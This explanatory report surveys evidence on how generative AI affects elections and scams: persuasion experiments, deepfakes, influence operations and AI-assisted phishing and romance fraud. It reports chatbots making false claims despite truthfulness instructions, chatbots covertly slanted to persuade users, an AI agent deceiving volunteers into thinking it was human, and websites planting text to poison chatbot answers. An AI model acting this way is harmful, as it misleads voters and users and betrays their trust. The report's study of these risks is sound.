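In the other study, published in *Nature*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to chat with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. Argyle, in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on both studies, notes that the effect was weakest in the polarised United States, where most voters presumably already had firm views of Trump. Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts*, reports that the chats lasted about six minutes and that a similar test on a Massachusetts ballot measure produced larger shifts.

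Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* reports that arguments based on facts worked better than talk about the candidates' personalities, and that the chatbots made false claims despite instructions to be truthful. In all three countries, models arguing for the right-wing candidate made more false claims. A voter who hears from both sides' chatbots could therefore get worse information from one than from the other, even if neither campaign asked for lies. Nature Asia (2025) adds that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, which may have made some people wary and led others to play along.

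### Newer models against adverts and debaters

Early chatbots were no more persuasive about politics than ordinary campaigning. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that two Claude models were about as persuasive as videos of people arguing the same case, including real campaign adverts.

Newer models did better in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which tested seven of them on 19,145 people. Chatbots raised the share of people who supported cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video advert. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 and 5.9, but the 5.9 comes from the earlier study and is adjusted for differences between the participants. Claude models were the most persuasive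 and Grok the least.

This study also casts some doubt on the idea that chatbots persuade people mainly through facts. Instructions to use information raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut that of GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0. Opinions shifted more in conversations where the chatbot suggested a practical step, such as calling a representative, but not in those with more sources and numbers. Chatbots may suggest action mainly to people who are already changing their minds, so this doesn't show that the suggestions persuaded anyone. The study covered only two issues, whereas Hackenburg's covered hundreds, so it probably shows that the benefit of facts depends on the model rather than that facts have no benefit.

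A skilled person is a harder test for a chatbot than an advert, because a person can reply. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had models and people argue for the same policies in live text chats with British participants. The human debaters included four world champions, chose the issues themselves and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

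| Who argued | Shift in opinion, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| People recruited at random | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters, after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The models' main advantage was speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the models produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made a model write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. The canvassers might have done better on a doorstep, where they can see the other person's face.

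Participants were very poor at spotting a persuasive chatbot's false claims. Whether they felt that it had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of its claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

### Opinions, actions and time

An opinion matters in an election only if the person who holds it votes. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Talking to a persuasive chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

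The chatbot versions that changed opinions most differed from those that got the most people to sign a petition. Arguing with information was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points. Opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A campaign might therefore gain more by using chatbots to get its own supporters to vote than by trying to convert opponents. But the experiment didn't measure voting, and signing a petition straight after a chat is much easier than going to a polling station weeks later.

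The effects on opinion fade, though not completely. In the 2025 *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, 57% of the chatbot's effect on views about immigration remained after five weeks. Five to ten months after the study that tested debaters, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A conversation in spring would therefore have little influence on a vote in November unless more conversations followed.

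### A secret experiment on Reddit

The participants in these trials had agreed to take part. In a field test that became public in April 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to write comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The people who replied didn't know they were talking to software. The researchers' accounts posted 1,783 comments over four months, according to The Decoder.

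Some of the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, Retraction Watch reported in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers acknowledged breaking the forum's rules but argued the subject was important enough to justify it. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Reddit considered legal action, and the university said the results would not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

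The forum's users award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view, and the researchers reported that their AI comments earned deltas at a higher rate than nearly all human users. This is weak evidence that AI argues better than people. Human users choose which posts to answer, so the two groups may not have faced equally stubborn opponents. Readers may also have deferred to the AI's invented identities, such as a rape victim, and a person telling the same lie might have done just as well. People post on this forum because they are willing to reconsider, and a delta doesn't show what they believed a week later.

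Still, nobody paid these users to read the comments, and some of them said they had changed their minds. The experiment therefore shows that AI can persuade people outside a paid survey, at least where they have come to debate.

### Can't voters just ignore it?

Chen and colleagues divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Most experiments test only the second step because they pay people to receive the message. Outside an experiment, most voters aren't looking for an argument, and they can close the chat. Including the cost of reaching voters, the team estimated that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, but that traditional methods were much easier to use on a large scale. Newer models are more persuasive, which might lower the cost, but this doesn't make people more willing to talk to them.

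A campaign in Wisconsin gives some idea of how many voters will chat with a political chatbot. Before a state Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting one candidate had an AI assistant text 1.1 million voters and offer to answer questions. Thousands chatted with it, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Even if 11,000 did, that would be only 1% of the voters texted, and many of those who chatted may have already supported the candidate.

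A company that owns a popular chatbot already has a daily audience, and it could quietly instruct the model to favour one side. In May 2025, xAI's Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball. Users noticed at once, but they might not notice a subtler slant.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this on 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. They built a chatbot similar to ChatGPT and paid people to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly assigned some participants to spend eight weeks using a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. This version was meant to mention the policy only where it fitted naturally, such as in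 a conversation about jobs. Another group used the ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

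The effect of hidden persuasion on attitudes was barely distinguishable from zero, and the 1-point shift in support could easily be due to chance. The 21-point figure may overstate how many votes an open conversation would change, because the researchers counted neutral answers as votes against the payment, so a supporter who merely became unsure counted as a lost vote.

Hidden persuasion had so little effect partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even after the team added economic news and suggested topics to prompt more of them. Even among people who received at least one argument, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. This is probably because a passing remark about a policy in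 a reply about household budgets is a weak argument.

Some users seem to have sensed the slant. On average, people who used the slanted chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group did, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they trusted it about as much and used it about as often during the study, so many probably noticed nothing. Noticing the slant may weaken its effect. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT was less successful at correcting mistaken beliefs about economics when people thought it was politically biased.

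A determined company could do more than Velez and colleagues did. They changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could also train a model to persuade. Their participants also knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material. But the team chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views, and they expect smaller effects on more divisive issues. Even a tiny effect could matter if it reached enough people. If one company's chatbot reached half of all voters and switched 1% of their votes from one candidate to the other, the margin would move by one percentage point. A chatbot can persuade people only through what it writes, so outsiders could detect such a slant by regularly sending it the same questions and checking whether its answers change.

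### When voters ask for advice

Surveys find that 10% to 15% of Americans use chatbots to learn about elections, according to Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*. These conversations are a tiny share of chatbot use. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, which makes Claude, for the last week of September 2026. About 0.5% of American conversations with Claude that week concerned elections or voting, and users asked whom to vote for in about 0.01%. Both sets of figures can be right, since someone who asks about an election once a year may use a chatbot for hundreds of other things.

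The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who asked Claude how to vote strategically in the Los Angeles mayoral primary to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt. Claude recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass, over City Council member Nithya Raman. People who ask about politics are often politically engaged and unlikely to switch parties, but this voter was torn between two candidates and wanted a recommendation. A slanted answer might influence a voter like her more than weeks of passing remarks would.

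A chatbot that only informs people doesn't seem to change how they vote. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some California voters a chatbot based on the official guide to the November 2024 ballot measures, and others an ordinary digital guide. The chatbot helped people answer detailed questions and made them less overconfident, but it had no clear effect on whether they said they had voted or which way. In experiments with nearly 2,900 voters under 35 who supported no party, Macdonald (2026) found that a chatbot that explained where the parties stood also greatly improved their knowledge.

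## Has generative AI changed the course of elections?

No one has shown that generative AI decided an election or measured how many votes it moved in one. People have tried to sway elections with deepfakes, which show real people saying or doing things they never said or did. They have also used chatbots in influence operations, which are covert, organised attempts to shape public opinion. Most voters encounter this material as a short video, a phone call or an article, so experiments in which people argue with a chatbot for ten minutes are a poor guide to its effect.

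### From a fake phone call to planted text

Two days before the New Hampshire presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters got a phone call in which a copy of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. A political consultant, Steve Kramer, had hired a New Orleans street magician to make the recording. The magician said it took 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact. The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million. State prosecutors also charged him with 13 felonies, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025. Biden easily won the primary as a write-in candidate, though the call may have kept some people at home.

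A few days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news bulletin spread on Facebook in which the candidate Catherine Connolly appeared to withdraw from the race. She won with about 63% of first-preference votes. If she had lost narrowly, many people would have blamed the video, even if it had changed the same number of votes.

Some propagandists also use AI to invent journalists. In 2023 a pro-government site in Bangladesh posted a video in which a newsreader, generated with cheap commercial software, accused American diplomats of interfering in the country's coming election. Ingram, in *AI-generated deepfakes are not the problem*, notes that it is unclear whether the video had any effect. The ruling party won an overwhelming majority, but the main opposition party had boycotted the vote.

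A Russian operation known as Stop News also used an AI newsreader on YouTube and TikTok. OpenAI counted about 255,000 views for the operation's 50 YouTube videos, an average of 5,100 each, and found no sign that anyone had re-shared the videos or that news outlets had cited them. In August 2025 the operation's main "Newstop Africa" account on X had 172 followers.

Chatbots can misinform voters without anyone intending it. After Biden withdrew from the presidential race in July 2024, Grok wrongly told users that the deadline for changing the ballot had passed in several states, and five states' top election officials complained to Elon Musk. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, Kevin Greene of Princeton University tested chatbots and AI search summaries on when, where and how to vote. About 92% to 95% of the answers were accurate, according to *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*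 (Bode and Groome, 2026), and accuracy was lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese.

Bode and Groome also cite a Pew survey in which 8% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. If each of those roughly 21 million people had asked one question about how to vote, chatbots would have given them between one and two million wrong answers. Most of them presumably asked about something else, though, and nobody knows how many people missed their chance to vote because of a chatbot's mistake.

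A propagandist can also publish text in the hope that chatbots will find it and repeat it. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that published millions of articles in 2024 despite having few human readers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in a third of its tests. Later that year, researchers writing in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* tested four chatbots and found false claims in only 5% of replies, mainly on narrow subjects that reliable sources had hardly covered. The two teams asked different questions, which probably explains much of the gap. Planted text seems to work best on subjects with little other coverage, and the main candidates in a national election are widely covered.

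American campaigns now openly try to influence what chatbots write about their candidates. The left-wing group Run for Something has a platform that tracks what chatbots write and suggests how to change it, according to *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), an article from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. "We're campaigning for the AI vote now," said Eric Wilson, who runs a conservative group that studies which sources the models cite. Voters who read a chatbot's answer may not realise that a campaign helped shape it, although publishing accurate facts about a candidate where a chatbot will find them isn't deceptive.

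### How many election deepfakes were there in 2024?

For the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections worldwide. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis used an AI clone of it to talk to voters, and told them he was doing so. Four of the other 39 were financial scams that used politicians' faces, which leaves 35 cases of political deception.

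For each of the 39 deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what it would have cost to make something similar without AI, for instance by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. Their estimates never exceeded a few hundred dollars, so in their view none of the cases needed AI. An impersonator could have recorded the fake Biden message, for example. They also cite a News Literacy Project count of misinformation about the US election, in which "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut video, were seven times as common as AI-generated content.

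Their explanation is that fakes are easy to make but hard to get in front of people who don't already agree with them. Partisans look for stories that fit their views and don't care much about quality, so a crude edit works as well on them as a deepfake. Most other people never see the fakes or don't believe them. If this is right, fakes that are easier to make will mostly compete for the same small audience.

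The cost estimates support this argument less well than the counts do. A few hundred dollars per video is trivial for one video but not for 1,000 videos in 20 languages, and AI lowers the price per video. The database also includes only cases that journalists noticed. Kapoor and Narayanan call the low total surprising and accept that many entries may be missing, though they point out that a similar list by the German Marshall Fund had only 133. They had predicted before the elections that AI would not cause a flood of misinformation.

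The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, reached similar conclusions with a different method. Its researchers first examined 112 national elections held since the start of 2023. They found signs of AI interference in 19, but no clear evidence that the results had differed from what polls predicted. They then identified 16 viral AI fakes in Britain's 2024 general election and 11 in that year's European Parliament and French elections combined. Comparing results with polls can reveal only large effects, because polls are often wrong by several points for other reasons. The comparison also wouldn't show the effect of a fake that changed people's minds before they were polled, because the polls would already include it.

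PolitiFact reported that AI also had little to do with two of the most widespread falsehoods of the 2024 US campaign, about immigrants eating pets and about the government's response to two hurricanes.

### AI adverts in the 2026 midterms

By October 2026 the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks American political advertising, had found 220 adverts with AI-generated material in that year's campaigns. They were worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, Xinhua reported. The project says its figure is almost certainly too low because AI is hard to detect. Better detection may explain some of the increase, but it is unlikely to explain all of a more than 2,000-fold rise.

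Most of the adverts came from Republican campaigns and showed Democratic opponents in invented scenes, according to *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (Walker, 2026). One showed the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed laughing at a card that read "Death to America". *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) describes others that featured defaced Bibles and upscale dinners. Most of the adverts didn't disclose that they contained AI-generated material, according to *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (Raw Story, 2026).

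The Wesleyan count isn't directly comparable with the 78 cases from 2024, because it covers paid adverts in one country and doesn't sort them by intent to deceive. Some adverts show scenes so absurd that many viewers probably took them as cartoons. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of people who make such material, found that influencers and political consultants often make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote their own side, because hidden attacks carry legal and reputational risks. Those risks evidently didn't deter the American campaigns that made unlabelled attack adverts.

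The adverts are also a better test of Kapoor and Narayanan's theory than anything in 2024, because the campaigns paid to put them in front of ordinary voters. They don't seem to have changed the outcome. Javaid (2026) notes in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won his Senate race in Texas. Republican strategists told her that campaigns were still learning how to use AI. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) also concluded that neither the adverts nor foreign interference seemed to change the outcome.

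This is a reasonable first impression, not a measurement of the adverts' effect. Republicans made most of the AI adverts and then did badly, so the adverts may have failed or even backfired. But the president's party usually loses ground in midterms, and Republicans might have done slightly worse without the adverts. Talarico, similarly, might have won by more without them.

### Russian and Iranian operations

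In October 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two campaigns whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. The operators of the Russian campaign mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, though some of their work seemed aimed at politics in Argentina and Bolivia. They ran a supposed research centre and recruited local people who apparently didn't know whom they were working for, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread widely enough that officials denied them.

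The operators of the Iranian accounts invented seven journalists and used their names to pitch articles about the war between the United States and Iran. Roughly a dozen outlets, mostly small or medium-sized, published or republished nearly 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had almost 2 million followers on Facebook, but that figure doesn't show how many of them saw a given article there. The operators also posted batches of AI-written comments on social media, which drew few likes or replies.

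OpenAI rates such campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign's message travelled beyond the accounts that started it. Ben Nimmo, now OpenAI's lead investigator of influence operations, proposed the scale in a 2020 paper published by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) explains the top and bottom categories, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) gives the latest ratings.

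| Category | How far the message spread | Example from OpenAI's reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | China-linked posts attacking OpenAI |
| 2 | Several platforms or communities | The Iranian comments |
| 3 | Several platforms and several communities | Stop News, as first rated in 2024 |
| 4 | News media outside the operation | The Iranian articles |
| 5 | Celebrities or politicians respond | The Russian operation in Latin America |
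| 6 | A change of policy, violence or other concrete action | None so far |

The Russian operation was the first OpenAI had placed in category 5. Its operators said they had impersonated a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported that one of these events took place. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's admirers from entering the country, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

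One politician's comment was therefore enough for the second-highest rating. The scale is useful for comparing how far campaigns' messages spread, such as whether they reached a parliament or stayed among fake accounts. But it doesn't measure how many people saw or believed a message, so a category 5 campaign may have changed fewer votes than a category 2 one.

It is also unclear how much AI added. The Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and AI-generated fakes were a minority of their work. They could have impersonated the education authority without AI. AI probably mattered more to the Iranians. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI helped them write English authentic enough for real outlets to publish, and that they would have struggled much more a few years ago.

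Most of the operations OpenAI has exposed were far less successful. None of the first five, exposed in 2024, rated above category 2. In June 2025, Nimmo said that the latest operations had mostly been stopped early and hadn't reached large audiences (KPBS, 2025). In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a fake Israeli think tank and reported that it too had reached only small audiences.

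### Why nobody has measured a swing in votes

To estimate how many votes a fake changed, researchers would first need to know who saw or heard it. Platforms publish view counts, but these can include foreigners, children and repeat views. Fakes sent by private message or phone call usually have no public count.

The effect is also likely to be very small compared with everything else that moves votes. Suppose a fake video gets a million views during a campaign in a state where 5 million people vote. If half the views come from the state's voters, and each of them watches twice, then 250,000 voters have seen it. If a fifth of these are still open to persuasion, and 2% of those switch sides, the video changes 1,000 votes and moves the margin by 2,000 votes, or 0.04 percentage points. A poll of 1,000 people couldn't detect that change, because its margin of error is about 3 points. Even a randomised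 trial that showed the video to only one of two groups would need about half a million participants to reliably detect that 0.4% of viewers had switched.

An effect too small to measure could still decide a close election. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. But in a race that close, the weather or a confusing ballot paper could also have made the difference, so it would be odd to credit the result to a deepfake alone.

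Larger effects might be measurable if campaigns cooperated. Researchers could pick towns at random to receive an AI-generated advert, then compare their official results with those of similar towns that received an advert made without AI. Campaigns have little reason to agree to this in public, and nobody could ethically run the experiment with a forged recording.

Researchers' knowledge of covert campaigns is also skewed towards the ones that were caught. OpenAI can see what people do with ChatGPT, but not what they do with a model that runs on their own computers. Linvill thinks the Russians were caught partly because they had ChatGPT write their reports, so more careful operators may still be at work. But operators also exaggerate their success. OpenAI warns that the Russians took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and operators may write such accounts for whoever pays them.

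OpenAI also has its own interests. It wants to build data centres, and in June 2026 it exposed foreign accounts that posed as Americans opposed to them. CyberScoop notes that OpenAI didn't claim foreigners had caused the opposition, and that it rated the campaigns only 1 and 2.

Romania comes closest to being an exception. In December 2024, its Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election, partly because of undisclosed uses of digital technology and AI in the campaign. But the intelligence documents the government had released mainly described coordinated TikTok accounts and paid influencers. The court didn't estimate how many votes the accounts and influencers had changed, or how many AI had changed.

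### Do voters now doubt real recordings?

Even if deepfakes change few votes directly, they could do harm by making people doubt real recordings. Experts who spoke to CNA after the midterms thought the real damage might be lost trust and deeper divisions. A politician could also exploit the doubt by dismissing a genuine recording as fake, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. In August 2024, Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of a large crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was AI-generated, although thousands of people had been there and many had filmed it.

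The political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether such claims work. In experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, they showed people reports of real politicians' scandals, followed in some cases by the politician's claim that the story was misinformation. The claim won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had seen it on video, which suggests that people still trusted video. However, the researchers ran the experiments before anyone could make a convincing video by typing a sentence, so the result for video may no longer hold.

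There is also some experimental evidence of a more general loss of trust. In a 2020 study by Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick, about 2,000 British adults watched versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. The deepfake left more people unsure than deceived, and those who were unsure trusted news on social media less. But participants answered straight after watching, so the study can't show whether the distrust lasted.

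Some extra doubt is sensible now that fakes are common. Whether it does harm depends on how well people can tell real recordings from fake ones. Voters who used to believe every clip are better off if they now believe only the genuine ones, but they lose a source of facts if they now disbelieve everything. Surveys that measure only trust in the news can't distinguish between these outcomes.

Chatbots may not be much help to voters trying to spot deepfakes. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports on tests of popular chatbots that the Brennan Center for Justice, an American legal institute, ran between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently pushed back against conspiracy theories about elections, but most couldn't recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves.

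Voters can also be misled by a recording they correctly judge to be real. In May 2024 a video of Rachael Maskell, a British member of parliament, spread among right-wing users who objected to her support for immigration. It looked like a deepfake because her lips didn't seem to match her words and the BBC logo appeared to move. Verdict reports that the video was real but dated from a rally for refugees in 2015. A voter who knew it was genuine could still have believed that her remarks were recent.

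## How much do scammers gain from generative AI?

Scammers use generative AI to write and translate messages and to impersonate people, and small experiments suggest that it makes their work cheaper and sometimes more convincing. But nobody has measured how much extra money it earns them. In the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), losses from complaints that mention AI total $893 million. The losses caused by AI could be much higher or lower.

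In most large scams, the scammer finds targets, contacts them, builds trust (often by impersonating someone), and then gets them to pay. AI changes some of these stages much more than others.

### Finding targets and writing to them

Phishing means sending messages that seem to come from a trustworthy sender to get the recipient to click a link, give away a password or send money. Sending the same message to a million people was already easy before AI. Tailoring a message to one person, known as spear phishing, works better but used to take scammers a lot of time.

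In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) built a tool that looked people up online and wrote each of them an email, for about four cents each. When the researchers did the same work by hand for four people, they averaged 34 minutes per person. The tool found accurate and useful information in 88% of cases, but the participants had already told the researchers their university and field, which made them easier to find.

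A simplified version of the team's economic model shows why the cost matters:

expected profit per email = chance that the recipient pays × amount paid − cost of the email

Suppose one recipient in 1,000 loses $500, so each email brings in 50 cents on average. A scammer who pays someone $10 an hour to research and write the emails spends $5.67 on each and loses money. If AI produces the same emails for four cents each, the scammer makes a profit. AI could make it worthwhile to target people whom scammers used to ignore, even if its emails are no more convincing than a person's. Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable with large audiences, but the estimate comes from a model that uses some assumed values, not from scammers' accounts.

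The researchers tested the emails on 101 people, recruited mostly around universities, who agreed to receive targeted marketing emails. They randomly assigned the participants to four groups and counted how many clicked on a link.

| Email | What it drew on | Share who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, adapted to pass spam filters | A loose link to university life | 12% |
| Written by human experts | The group's background as students and researchers | 54% |
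| Written by AI | Each person's own work and interests | 54% |
| Written by AI, checked by a person | Each person's own work and interests | 56% |

The AI did about as well as the experts, but with only about 25 people in each group, the true gap between them could be more than 25 percentage points in either direction. The AI also had more information to use, because the experts sent everyone in their group the same email. The large gap between the AI emails and the spam probably depends more on relevance than on who wrote them. A click is also only the first step in a scam, and many people who click would stop when a website asked for their bank details.

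In 2025, Reuters tested whether phishing emails written by chatbots would fool older people. Reporters had five chatbots write several dozen emails and chose the nine that seemed most likely to work. Heiding then sent several of them to each of 108 volunteers from a retirement community and a computer club in California. About 11% of the volunteers clicked on a link.

This test had no human-written emails for comparison, so it can't show whether AI made the emails more effective. Reuters also cites a figure from the security company Proofpoint, whose clients' employees fell for 5.8% of simulated phishing emails. The older volunteers weren't necessarily easier to fool than those employees, because the 11% is a share of people, each of whom received several emails.

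The emails that drew clicks came from Meta AI, Grok and Claude. Meta said it invests in safeguards, and Anthropic said phishing violates its usage policy and that users who do it can lose their accounts. Grok's developer, xAI, didn't respond. Google retrained Gemini after Reuters reported that the chatbot had also written a phishing email, though the volunteers received none from Gemini.

It is hard for a chatbot to reliably refuse requests for phishing emails, because a good phishing email can look just like a legitimate one. The difference is the sender's intention, which the chatbot can't see.

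AI can also help to block phishing. When Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet whether emails were suspicious, it recognised 97% of 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of 18 legitimate ones. With so few legitimate emails tested, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 15%, which would be unacceptable for an email provider.

### Weeks of conversation

Simon, an American widower, met "Emily" online soon after his wife of 43 years died. Over the next few months he lost $800,000 to her, according to an investigation by the Associated Press (AP) and FRONTLINE in Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026). Emily didn't exist, and the reporters used leaked documents and cryptocurrency records to trace the money to a compound in Myanmar. Simon would have had trouble telling from the messages alone whether a person or a chatbot wrote them.

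In what researchers call romance-baiting, a scammer builds a romance or friendship with the victim over weeks or months, then steers them towards a fake investment. Much of the work takes place in compounds in Southeast Asia, where criminal groups force trafficked people to do it.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) reports interviews with 145 insiders, most of them survivors of this forced labour. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff only found targets and chatted with them. This text-based work follows scripts, so a chatbot could plausibly do much of it.

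From late 2024 the team also asked about AI. All 34 insiders interviewed in that period said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mostly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. Three former forced labourers gave Reuters similar accounts. The researchers found many of their interviewees through charities and survivor networks, so the 34 aren't a random sample of scammers, but ChatGPT probably isn't rare in the compounds. OpenAI told Reuters that it works to identify and disrupt scammers' use of ChatGPT.

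Translation may be the biggest change at this stage. A worker who speaks only Chinese can now chat with a victim in fluent Spanish or Arabic, so a compound can reach more countries without recruiting people who speak their languages.

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether AI could build trust on its own. They recruited volunteers for what they described as a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted with two partners for a week, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers believed both partners were people, but one was an AI agent running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. To seem human, it made small typing errors and waited before replying. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

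Of the 22 people who finished, 46% installed the app at the AI's request and 18% at the human's. They also rated the AI as more trustworthy than the human and sent it at least 70% of their messages, and one called its companionship "almost addictive".

The difference in installations was about six people. The two partners also recommended different apps, a productivity app from the AI and a puzzle app from the human, and some volunteers may have had more use for the first. The human partners were university employees with six hours of training who fitted the chats into their working day, and experienced scammers would probably have done better. Neither partner asked for money, and a person who will install a free app for a friendly stranger may still refuse to send $50,000. The trial shows that an AI can pass as human for a week with people who aren't expecting one, which matters a great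 deal for this kind of scam.

The scam compounds didn't seem to be replacing their workers with AI yet. Insiders said that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for automated access to AI models, though falling AI prices may since have changed this. Senior staff also handled the last stage of the scam, because one clumsy message could waste weeks of preparation. If AI takes over the earlier stages, criminals will have less reason to traffic people, but police will have fewer compounds to raid.

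Companies can't easily stop this use of AI by scanning messages. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through three popular safety filters, which flagged none of them. Most of the messages are friendly and contain no illegal requests. A scammer might ask an AI to translate a warm reply into Portuguese, but so might someone writing to a real partner.

### Copied faces and voices

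AI can also make an impersonation more realistic. The best-known case involved Arup, a British engineering company. In January 2024 an employee in its Hong Kong office received a message, supposedly from the chief financial officer, about a secret transaction. The employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video call with what looked and sounded like the finance chief and other colleagues. Hong Kong police said everyone else on the call was a deepfake. The employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million).

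This is unusually good evidence that AI made a difference, because the employee had doubted the written message and paid only after the video call. Without the deepfakes, the scammers might have succeeded with a phone call, but one supposed executive on the phone would probably have been less persuasive than a meeting full of familiar faces.

Scammers use a simpler version of the same trick on families. In July 2025, Sharon Brightwell of Florida answered a call from someone crying who sounded like her daughter and said she had caused a car accident. A man posing as a lawyer then asked for bail money, and Brightwell handed over $15,000 in cash. She told local reporters she had been certain it was her daughter's voice. Her family believes scammers cloned it from online videos.

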